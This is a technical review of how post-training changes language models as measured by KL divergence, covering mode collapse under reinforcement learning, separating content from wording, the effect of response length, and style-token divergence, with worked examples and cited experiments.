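### Why training on rewards narrows a model

SFT can narrow a model because the example responses are more alike than the pretraining text. In reinforcement learning, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. If one response scores highest, the best policy is to give it every time.

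A weak KL penalty still allows the ideal model to be very narrow. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show that with a penalty of β = 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 higher than an alternative that started out equally likely ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely. A stronger penalty can make the model prefer a different answer. In one of their simulations, the more familiar of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the less familiar one a reward of 1. Their formula predicts that the model will switch to the less familiar answer as β falls below about 0.13, and the simulated optimum did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

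Penalising the forward KL instead does not reliably keep a model's outputs varied, because it changes the shape of the target distribution but can still leave it narrow.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. This is more narrowing than theory suggests, because with equal rewards the ideal result keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A model should therefore stop giving one of the answers only if it hardly ever gave it before.

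The process of training can account for the difference. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. For outcomes i and j,

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where t is training time and a is the advantage, meaning the outcome's reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but each is multiplied by its own probability. The more common answer therefore pulls ahead.

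Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with 0.1, and a wrong answer with 0.6. By the time this process makes it 90% accurate, the correct answers have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10. At 99% accuracy they have 0.95 and 0.04, so the odds between them have risen from 3:1 to 24:1. The KL from the starting model is then 1.02 nats. An equally accurate model that kept the original odds would have a KL of 0.86 nats. The extra 0.16 nats comes from narrowing that didn't improve accuracy.

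Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. They propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which removes the advantage of common outcomes. An ordinary KL penalty may be enough in simple settings. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) simulated a choice among 100 actions, with two separate groups of rewarded actions. They trained the model with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against others for the same prompt, and it kept both groups at every penalty above zero that they tried.

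In the same simulation, self-distillation made the model collapse onto one group at every penalty strength. In self-distillation, a copy of the model sees a correct solution and then acts as the teacher. Common solutions are more likely to become the teacher's example, and the teacher then favours responses that resemble it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that this can widen the gap between correct answers even in the ideal result, which does not happen when all correct answers earn equal rewards.

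### Counting solutions instead of tokens

Entropy per token cannot distinguish a model with many solutions from one with many ways to phrase the same solution. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems where a program checks whether a response is correct and identifies which solution it uses. The tasks are graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and planning a snack from a list of ingredients. They measure variety as the chance that two correct responses to the same problem use different solutions.

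For Qwen2.5-3B, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three RLVR methods and the five tasks. In the Python task, the model originally solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way, but after one kind of training it did so for as few as 22. The checker ignores wording, so this is a loss of variety in content. That loss raises KL even if the trained model finds no solutions that the starting model lacked.

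The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B narrowed to an extreme degree. Before training, eight attempts at a Python problem produced almost eight different texts on average. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, all eight attempts were identical in each of five runs. The KL is then the negative log-probability of that one text under the reference model.

d'Aliberti and colleagues then trained the same small model with KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.3. In the snack task, the strongest penalty kept variety at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. In algebra the same penalty left variety at only 0.10, and the success rate was 21%. Their own method reached 82% there with even less variety, 0.04. It saves one example of each solution found during training and practises them all equally. A strong KL penalty thus preserved variety where the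 starting model already had plenty of it, but in algebra it came with far lower accuracy.

Frontier models can be very narrow too. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, coloured every graph correctly in one test, but eight attempts at the same graph gave only 1.16 different colourings on average. Without a comparison with its base model, it is unclear how much of this narrowness came from post-training.

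### Training that does not lower entropy

Some of the narrowing comes from details of the training algorithm. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual upper limit of 20%, a token at 1% stops being reinforced once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can't reach its limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it, even with a KL penalty. When the two limits were equal, training on random rewards, which contain no information about the task, lowered entropy in models from several families.

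Raising the upper limit can stop or reverse the fall in entropy. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with upper limits of 20% and 28%. Entropy fell steadily at 20% but rose at 28%, and accuracy on the test problems was much better at 28%. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, describes a similar effect in a 3-billion-parameter model, where a higher limit maintained entropy on mathematics problems. The developers did not use a KL penalty because they expected the model to move far from its starting point and found that the penalty mainly hindered training.

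Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, agree that many standard algorithms lower entropy by default, and report better final models when they control entropy directly. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that training on correct responses sampled at a high temperature raised entropy while keeping the reward competitive.

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) distilled larger post-trained Qwen3 models into Qwen3-0.6B-Base. With every teacher, training on the forward KL from teacher to student raised the student's entropy, and training on the reverse KL lowered it. Learning from a post-trained model therefore does not in itself make the student narrower.

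These experiments tracked entropy, not KL from the starting model. But if the entropy of whole responses has not fallen, all of that KL must come from the surprise shift. In the "1 or 2" task, for example, GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards so that the ideal model would give both answers equally often, and many of their runs came close. Suppose the starting model's valid answers were 80% 1s and 20% 2s. Moving to an even split would add 0.22 nats of KL and raise entropy by 0.19 nats. Collapsing entirely onto 1 would add the same amount of KL but lower entropy by 0.50 nats.

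Higher entropy per token does not guarantee more varied answers, either. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained models on science questions, self-distillation produced higher token entropy than GRPO, but the self-distilled models solved fewer additional problems when given extra attempts.

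## Separating form from content, and the effect of length

KL divergence, like token entropy, does not distinguish a change of phrasing from a change of answer. If researchers can decide which responses mean the same thing, they can split the KL exactly into a part for content and a part for wording. Making that decision is much harder than the algebra, which takes a few lines. Length also complicates the measurement because KL accumulates with every token.

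### Content plus wording

Let M be the content of a response, for example the answer it gives, and suppose that every response y has exactly one content m. The probability of a response is the probability of its content times the probability of that wording given the content, so p(y) = p(m) p(y|m), and likewise for q. Taking logarithms of the ratio gives

log [p(y)/q(y)] = log [p(m)/q(m)] + log [p(y|m)/q(y|m)]

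and averaging over the trained model's responses gives

KL(response) = KL(M) + Σ p(m) KL( p(·|m) ‖ q(·|m) )

The first term compares how often the two models produce each piece of content. The second compares how they word that content, weighted by how often the trained model produces it. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) applies the same rule to formal grammars, with one term for whether a string belongs to a chosen part of the language and a weighted term each for the strings inside and outside that part.

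The second term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative, and KL(M) never exceeds the KL of the whole response. A small total KL therefore limits how much the probability of any answer can have changed. If the total for a prompt is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that no answer's probability can have risen or fallen by more than ten percentage points.

Suppose people ask whether to rent or buy a home. The reference model recommends each half the time and uses bullet points in 10% of its responses. The trained model recommends renting 60% of the time and uses bullet points in 95% of its responses. In both models, the layout is independent of the advice.

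| | Reference model | Trained model | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, buy | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Bullets, plain | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.994 |
| Total | | | 2.014 |

Content accounts for 1% of the KL, although a reader would probably care more about the advice than the bullets. The two answers started out equally likely, so even if the trained model recommended renting every time, content would contribute only log 2, or 0.69 nats, about a quarter of the new total. A low content share can therefore mean that the layout was rare before training, even if the answers changed a lot.

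### When layout and answer go together

The split is less clear-cut when form and content are correlated. Suppose the reference model uses bullets half the time, and recommends renting in 90% of its bulleted responses and 10% of its plain ones. Training raises the share of bulleted responses to 95% without changing the rate of renting recommendations within each layout. The overall share of responses that recommend renting rises from 50% to 86%, and the total KL is 0.49 nats.

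If we count content first, KL(M) is 0.29 nats, or 58% of the total. If we count layout first, layout accounts for all 0.49 nats, and the advice, conditional on layout, adds nothing. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how far the mix of answers has moved, and the second shows that the new layout is enough to account for that move.

Here the two KLs, computed separately, are 0.29 and 0.49, which add up to more than the total. The sum can also be too small. Suppose the reference model picks advice and layout by two independent coin flips, while the trained model still recommends renting half the time but always pairs renting with bullets and buying with plain text. Advice and layout each have a KL of zero on their own, but the total is 0.69 nats, all from the pairing. Taking content first seems the better default for judging how much the answers changed, since KL(M) does not depend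 on how anyone describes the form.

### Deciding which responses mean the same

KL(M) depends on how finely someone groups the responses. If every distinct text counts as its own content, KL(M) equals the total. If all responses fall into one group, it is zero. Splitting groups further can raise KL(M) but never lower it. In the first renting example, a tool that failed to match a bulleted recommendation with a plain one would count all 2.01 nats as content.

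Responses are easiest to group by content in mathematics, where they can be sorted by final answer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) does this with 32 responses per problem, and *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) with 256. The latter found that entropy over final answers fell after RLVR in two small Qwen2.5 models, even on questions the base model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the models often settled on wrong answers. Differences in form can still affect this grouping. *The Invisible Leash* puts all incomplete responses under one label, so a model that merely learned to finish in time would appear to have changed its answers.

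Answer matching also doesn't check how the model reached the answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems that the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the RLVR model. The models did not solve most of these problems by luck alone, but one sound derivation per problem does not show how many of the other correct answers rested on bad reasoning.

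A common method for free text puts two responses in the same group if each entails the other. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) surveys such methods and more flexible ones that use a language model as the judge. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers, gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. An entailment model would therefore tend to count added length as new content, and an encoder could miss a real change of answer. The first error matters more here because post-training often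 changes length.

Judge models do better, at least in mathematics. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to decide whether two reasoning steps were equivalent. It agreed closely with other models and with the researchers (Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), and a manual audit found five errors in 100 decisions. But a judge can match A with B and B with C yet rate A and C as different, while the chain rule requires each response to have exactly one content. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) puts all linked responses into one group, which restores consistency but risks joining two quite different answers through a run of near-matches.

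The instructions to the judge also determine what counts as content. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) instructs its judge to ignore expressions of doubt. One example in the prompt treats "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" as equivalent to "Bill Clinton". That suits a study of hedging, but in many other settings the difference between doubting a claim and asserting it would be the most important content in the response.

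Some changes are hard to classify as form or content even after reading the responses. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. With a reward for format as well as for the answer, the share of responses containing Python code rose from 35.1% to almost 100%, which by itself contributes about 1.05 nats. A judge model might well classify the code as content, but here it was closer to form, because the trained model did not work through the code to get its answer, and a second run without the format reward reached similar accuracy with much shorter responses.

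### Distances over meanings

No published study appears to have computed KL(M) for a post-trained language model. Several come close with other measures.

Eikema and colleagues fine-tuned models to add hedges such as "It is likely" that matched how consistently the model gave an answer. For each of 932 factual questions, they drew 20 responses from the original OLMo2 13B and 20 from the fine-tuned model, and had the judge sort all 40 into groups. They then compared the two models' group frequencies by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The two models were almost as close as two batches from the original model. When the fine-tuned model put its hedge in a separate sentence at the end, its answers shifted less than the original model's did when the prompt was reworded. The original model rarely hedged under the ordinary prompt, so the training must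 have added a good deal of KL even though the mix of answers hardly changed.

The comparison with a second batch from the same model is needed to show how much batches differ by chance. If a model gives two answers equally often, two batches of 20 will differ by about 0.13 on average. A real move from 50% to 60% is a distance of 0.10, so it would show up only in an average over many questions. The grouping was also imperfect. Its agreement with the researchers' hand grouping on ten questions averaged 0.48 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

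Total variation distance stays finite when a group appears in the trained model's sample but never in the reference model's, whereas KL becomes infinite. It also gives a lower bound on KL, which is always at least twice the square of the distance. For the move from 50% to 60%, the bound is 0.02 nats, almost exactly the true KL. The bound is far too low when rare answers become common. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response that rose to 5%, it is only 0.005 nats, about a hundredth of the KL.

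Other kinds of training can change content substantially. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match a target distribution of answers, and grouped 100 generated answers per question. Before fine-tuning, none of the model's answers matched the target on about 30% of questions. After fine-tuning, that share fell to 20% on the test questions and 10% on the training questions.

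*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares the KL between models with a semantic distance computed from sentence embeddings of ten responses per prompt. This method does not require groups, but tests by Hoche and colleagues suggest that such embeddings can place contradictory answers close together.

Saha and colleagues tried to separate a model's preferences over wording from its preferences over ideas. They collected about 20,000 solutions to 235 competition problems, merged equivalent steps into trees, and picked points where the solutions diverged. At each point they compared the choice between two wordings of the same step with the choice between two different steps. A model with a strong preference has low entropy over the choice.

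RLVR models had lower entropy over different steps than models trained only to imitate a stronger model's solutions. In three of four models, this drop was larger than the drop in entropy over wordings. When Saha and colleagues sampled 128 continuations at each of 200 points, RLVR also reduced the entropy over groups of equivalent steps, by 0.17 in Qwen3-8B and 0.43 in Gemma-3-12B. RLVR therefore narrows more than style, but these results don't divide the KL from the base model into style and content, because the comparison is with imitation-trained models and the preference scores average over tokens instead of using each continuation's full probability.

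### Where the token-wise sum records a change

Labeling each token as form or content and adding up the per-token KL under each label avoids grouping and gives the correct total. However, the KL from each choice is counted at the first token that reveals it, which may be an ordinary connective even when the choice is about content.

Suppose the reference model and the trained model have both drafted a wrong answer to a problem. The reference model continues with "So" 90% of the time and confirms the draft, and continues with "But" 10% of the time and corrects the mistake. Training swaps these two probabilities and changes nothing else. The KL at that position is 1.76 nats. The word that states the final answer contributes zero because the models are identical after "So" or "But", even though the share of corrected answers has risen from 10% to 90%. All 1.76 nats come from a change in content,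 but a method that classifies connectives as style would count none of them as content.

A change in form can also show up as divergence on a content word. Suppose both models always recommend pasta for dinner, but the reference model begins with "Sure" in 90% of its responses and the trained model always begins with "Pasta". The first word then contributes 2.3 nats, all of it on the name of the dish, although the trained model has only stopped saying "Sure".

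Real models often diverge most at such early, ambiguous points. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared RL-trained models with their base models on 500 competition problems. Per-token KL was largest near the opening and then fell sharply, whichever model had written the text. When the researchers gave the base version of Qwen3-14B a suitable opening cue, RL training added little further accuracy, so the first few words seem to have committed the model to a way of working, not just a style. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats the 10% of positions with the highest KL as decisions that RL changed. The base model's confidence was enough to locate them with an AUROC of up to 0.98, meaning that it ranked a high-KL position above a lower-KL one up to 98% of the time.

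High-KL tokens can be trivial too. *TISD* (2026) compared a student model with its teacher on 202 failed coding attempts. The position with the highest KL accounted for about 9% of a response's total, roughly 40 times the average position. The student's and teacher's tokens there often played the same role, such as two possible variable names or two different comments. High KL at a token therefore doesn't show by itself that the content differs, and this also applies to the evidence on style tokens in the next section. Researchers can check a particular token by sampling many continuations after each option and comparing the outcomes.

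*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) proposes a different training penalty, which is smaller when probability moves between tokens of similar meaning. This penalty gave better results than KL penalties on summarisation and dialogue. It should help with synonyms, which KL treats as no more alike than opposites. It would not solve the problem of "So" and "But", because the meanings of these words give little idea of how different the rest of the response will be.

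### Length as a multiplier

Length is a form variable that affects KL by setting how many per-token terms are summed. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) makes this explicit by treating the length as random. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response has a KL of 10 nats and a 1,000-token response has 20, although the average divergence from the reference per token is the same.

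Dividing by length removes this effect but hides others. If a model's responses grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens while its per-token KL falls from 0.02 to 0.01 nats, it looks half as far from the reference, although its total KL has doubled from 10 to 20 nats. A new greeting that adds 6.9 nats in total adds 0.069 per token to a 100-token response but 0.0069 to a 1,000-token one. Because KL tends to be highest near the opening, extra text at the end lowers the average even if nothing else has changed. The branching factor has the same problem, since it also falls as a response goes on.

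"Mean per-token KL" can also mean two different numbers. Suppose half of a model's responses each have 100 tokens and 10 nats of KL, and the other half each have 900 tokens and 9 nats. Averaging the two per-token rates gives 0.055 nats per token, while dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.019.

A better way to compare models whose responses differ in length is to report cumulative KL at fixed positions, such as after the first 100, 500 and 1,000 tokens. If two checkpoints have the same KL after 500 tokens, and one stops there while the other generates 500 more, the difference between their totals comes from the extra text.

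### Stopping, and the KL of length itself

A model ends its response by producing an end token, which has some probability at every position, so the per-token KL already includes the decision to stop or continue. Yang and colleagues treat a finished response as padded to a fixed maximum length with end tokens, each with probability 1. The padding adds nothing to the KL, and the first end token accounts for the decision to stop. Code that leaves this token out of the sum loses that part of the KL, and a length limit that cuts responses short also removes the KL from the tokens that would have followed.

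Since length is a function of the response, the chain rule applies to it as well:

KL(response) = KL(length) + expected KL(text given length)

KL(length) is one of the easier parts to estimate. Researchers can sample many responses from each model, sort the lengths into bins, and compute the KL between the two histograms. Wide bins merge different lengths, which can only lower the estimate.

The KL divergence from the change in length itself depends on how variable the reference model's lengths were. If the reference model stops with probability 1/250 at every token and the trained model with probability 1/500, the average length doubles but this adds only 0.31 nats. If lengths instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, moving the average from 250 to 500 adds 3.1 nats. With a standard deviation of 25, it adds 50. At 0.02 nats per token, the 250 extra tokens would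 indirectly add 5 nats in any of these cases, which can be much more or much less than the change in length itself contributes.

KL(length) also differs from the KL at the stopping decisions. Suppose the trained model always inserts a 200-token check of its work, which the reference model inserts in only 1 of 100 responses, and both models stop with the same probabilities afterwards. The trained model's responses are longer on average, but the end tokens contribute nothing to the KL, and all 4.6 nats come from the first word of the check. The order of the split matters here too, because a response can be longer because it has more padding or more facts.

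### How much training changes length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early measurements of the effect of length. The researchers used PPO to train SFT versions of Llama-7B against reward models on general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). To find how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted responses into 20-token bands and measured the improvement within each band.

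| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the SFT model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from moving to longer responses. The length-only reward replaced the reward model with a score for being close to a target length, and simulated judges liked the results about as much as those from the reward model. A preference for length among the judges could explain only part of this. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight SFT responses gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the length-only model from repetitive padding and pushed it towards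 more descriptive text.

Their longest-of-eight test also shows that responses can get much longer with little added KL. On RLCD, it raised the average length from 59 to 117 tokens, while the selection adds at most 1.20 nats of KL by the best-of-n formula. A stronger KL penalty did not reliably limit length. Tripling it cut the WebGPT average from 230 to 120 tokens but left the other two averages almost unchanged.

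Answers often grow longer under RLVR too, even though it has no reward model to favour long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to GRPO, which divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. Each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 100-token one. As a result, training favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones. They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO. Their corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, removes this division. In a small Qwen2.5 model, length still rose with reward, but it stopped climbing once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter.

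Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. This fits the explanation, but it could also mean that hard problems take more tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly cancel in GRPO, and that the bias is more serious in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of whole responses. Responses may also grow little early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), correct answers to 100 GSM8K questions averaged 212 tokens both before and after 100 steps of GRPO, while the average for wrong answers rose from 281 to 295.

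In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer responses simply reflect harder thinking. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR and selected a fixed set of questions that a given checkpoint already answered correctly at least 87.5% of the time. Accuracy on these questions stayed roughly flat through the rest of training, but by step 400 the responses were 40–45% longer than at the most concise checkpoint that had met the accuracy threshold. The additional text contained more words of hesitation and checking, and more repeated phrases. At a constant per-token KL, the extra length would raise total KL by 40–45% with almost no gain in accuracy on these questions.

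Wan and colleagues attribute the growth to spillover from hard problems. When every sampled answer to an easy question is correct, GRPO-style training favors none of them, so only the hard questions change the model, and the behavior it learns on them carries over to the easy ones. Training on hard questions alone raised the excess to 50–58%, with the same overall gain in accuracy. When they trained the model to match a slightly older copy of itself on the questions it had solved, the average excess fell from 19.0% to −3.7% on single-turn reasoning tasks, with accuracy at least as good.

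*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports similar growth, which it calls "length inertia", in a trillion-parameter model. Responses kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly. Some of the growth depended on the rule for stopping. When the format reward required only an opening tag for the reasoning, length rose rapidly while the reward stayed flat. A stricter format, which required the response to end right after a closing answer tag, prevented the model from adding useless text after its answer.

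## Where the divergence falls: style tokens, format and persona markers

Researchers can identify the words on which a trained model and its reference disagree most. In chat models these are often greetings, connectives, list markers and disclaimers, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that post-training mainly teaches a model how to talk to users. The pattern is well established, but it does not show that style accounts for most of the KL. Most of the studies count positions or average over a type of word, and neither method gives style's share of the total.

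### Ranking a chat model's words under its base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provided the original token-level evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They gave a chat model a request and had it write its most likely token at every step. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and preceding text, and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

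In responses to 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens from the chat version of Llama-2-7B were the base model's top choice (unshifted), and 92.2% were among its top three. The other 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5–7% that Lin and colleagues report across three pairs of models. The other two pairs were Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were post-trained with SFT only.

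The shifted tokens included "Hello", "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember", as well as tokens that open a list. In one example, the answer "Chihuahua" was unshifted, as were the dog's weight and length. Per-token KL fell as the responses went on, and by the end the base model gave the chat model's tokens a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the knowledge and that a suitable opening is enough to elicit it, which fits the nudging experiments described earlier.

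### Why counting positions does not give a share of KL

Two models can rank the same token first and still give it quite different probabilities. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which the base model ranks 92 first and the other eight are shifted. Training raises the probability of each shifted token from 0.05 to 0.90. It raises the probability of each of the other 92 to 0.99, from a base value that could be high or moderate. At each position, the probabilities of the alternative tokens stay in the same proportion to one another.

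| Base model's probability at the 92 positions | KL from the 92 positions | KL from the 8 shifted positions | Shifted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.8 nats | 19.0 nats | 96% |
| 0.60 | 42.2 nats | 19.0 nats | 31% |

Lin and colleagues' method would classify 92% of tokens as unshifted in both cases. In the second case, most of the KL comes from the model assigning higher probability to words it already favored, which a list of shifted tokens leaves out.

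A token's rank is also a poor guide to its probability under the base model. If the base model is 99% sure of one word, its second choice might have probability 0.005. A chat model that always writes that second choice adds 5.3 nats at a position that counts as marginal. At another position, a fourth choice with probability 0.15 would count as shifted but add only 1.9 nats.

The lists of frequently shifted words have a different weakness because they favour common words. Suppose each of 1,000 responses has one shifted "However" and five shifted content words, and all 5,000 content words are different. "However" would top the list with 1,000 occurrences, although five sixths of the shifted tokens were content words. Lin and colleagues' examples suggest that real responses are not like this, but a frequency list alone could not rule it out.

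### Supervised training moves more words than reinforcement learning

The kind of training makes a large difference to the divergence. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions, one with SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other with reinforcement learning (GRPO) that rewarded correct final answers. They then measured each version's KL from the base model, apparently per token, on competition problems (MATH-500) and on a test of following explicit instructions (IFEval).

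| Model | KL on MATH-500 | KL on IFEval | MATH-500 accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 60.4% | 69.2% |
| SFT | 0.372 | 0.283 | 77.2% | 41.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.084 | 0.019 | 87.8% | 70.0% |

On mathematics, the SFT model's KL divergence was more than four times the other model's, but it improved less. On IFEval, its divergence was about 15 times as large, and its performance got much worse. Using KL to measure learning would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order.

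The SFT figures above are for a model trained on direct solutions. Huan and colleagues also trained one on solutions from Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which the model writes out exploratory reasoning before it answers. They gave this model and the RL model a short puzzle about weights, and counted the tokens whose rank differed between the trained model and the base model. The RL model had 15 such tokens and the SFT model had 390, including many instances of "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". When the task was to write a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. The SFT model's shifted tokens again included "Hmm" and repeated "Wait"s, so it had apparently learned to deliberate even when writing an email.

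These are raw counts, so part of the gap is probably due to thinking-style responses being longer. Huan and colleagues also report an average rank shift of 10.6 for the model trained on direct solutions and 0.98 for the RL model. A few very unexpected tokens could dominate this average, because ranks can reach the tens of thousands. Still, all the measures show a larger shift for the SFT models than for the RL model. SFT trained the models on another model's phrasing as well as its mathematics, whereas RL trained the model on text it had generated itself.

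### Searching for differences with KL

KL can also be used for model diffing, which means finding out how two models differ without knowing in advance what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* on two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Both versions are stages of a finished product, and neither is a base model.

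They took responses that one version had written to real users' prompts and gave every position a score:

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two models' next-token distributions. At the highest-scoring positions, a language model described the differences between 20 short continuations sampled from each model. Most were in markup or small changes of wording. At one position, all 20 continuations from the newer version set an equation on its own line, while all 20 from the older version put it in the running text. At another, the newer version always used a heading and the older one always used bold type.

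The score itself favours such findings because it divides KL by entropy. Suppose one model chooses a certain markup 99% of the time and the other 1%. The KL is 4.5 nats and the entropies are tiny, so the score is 40. If one model recommends a treatment 80% of the time and the other 20%, the KL is 0.83 nats and the entropies are larger, so the score is 0.83. The markup has about five times the KL of the treatment but 48 times the score. Kempf and colleagues use this division to avoid positions where both models are merely uncertain, but many decisions about content occur at those positions.

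Even so, format changed substantially between the two versions. The share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Taking the newer version as the trained model, the change in tables alone implies a KL of at least 0.29 nats per response on average, and the change in equations at least 0.03. These are minimums because they are based only on whether a table or equation appears, with all prompts pooled.

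### Style words and mathematical words

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report KL separately for different types of word. They compare one model in two contexts, not a model before and after training. The "student" sees a mathematics problem, and the "teacher" sees the same problem with a worked solution added. The student writes a response, and at each position they compute the KL from the teacher's next-token distribution to the student's. They do this for three sizes of Qwen3, with thinking mode on or off for each role.

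The table gives the mean KL in nats per token. The column headings show who had thinking mode on.

| Model and type of token | Neither | Student only | Both | Teacher only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, style words | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematical words | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all other tokens | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, style words | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
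| Qwen3-4B, mathematical words | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, all other tokens | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, style words | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematical words | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, all other tokens | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

In every comparison, the average style word had 5 to 13 times the KL of the average mathematical word. These averages come from only ten problems.

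The share of total KL that falls on style words depends on how common those words are. Suppose 10% of tokens are style words, 20% are mathematical words and 70% are neither. Given the figures for Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, style words would account for 39% of the KL, mathematical words for 7% and the remaining tokens for 54%. So style words could have 11 times the average KL of mathematical words and still account for less than half of the total.

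The KL on style words also probably does not reflect a difference in style. When both roles have the same thinking mode, they differ mainly in that the teacher has seen a solution, which is a difference in content. Yet the divergence falls mostly on words such as "wait", "so" and "but", presumably because knowing the answer changes when a model stops to reconsider. As described earlier, a decision about content is counted at the small word that introduces it. Some of the KL may still be stylistic, because the teacher could pick up the solution's manner of writing.

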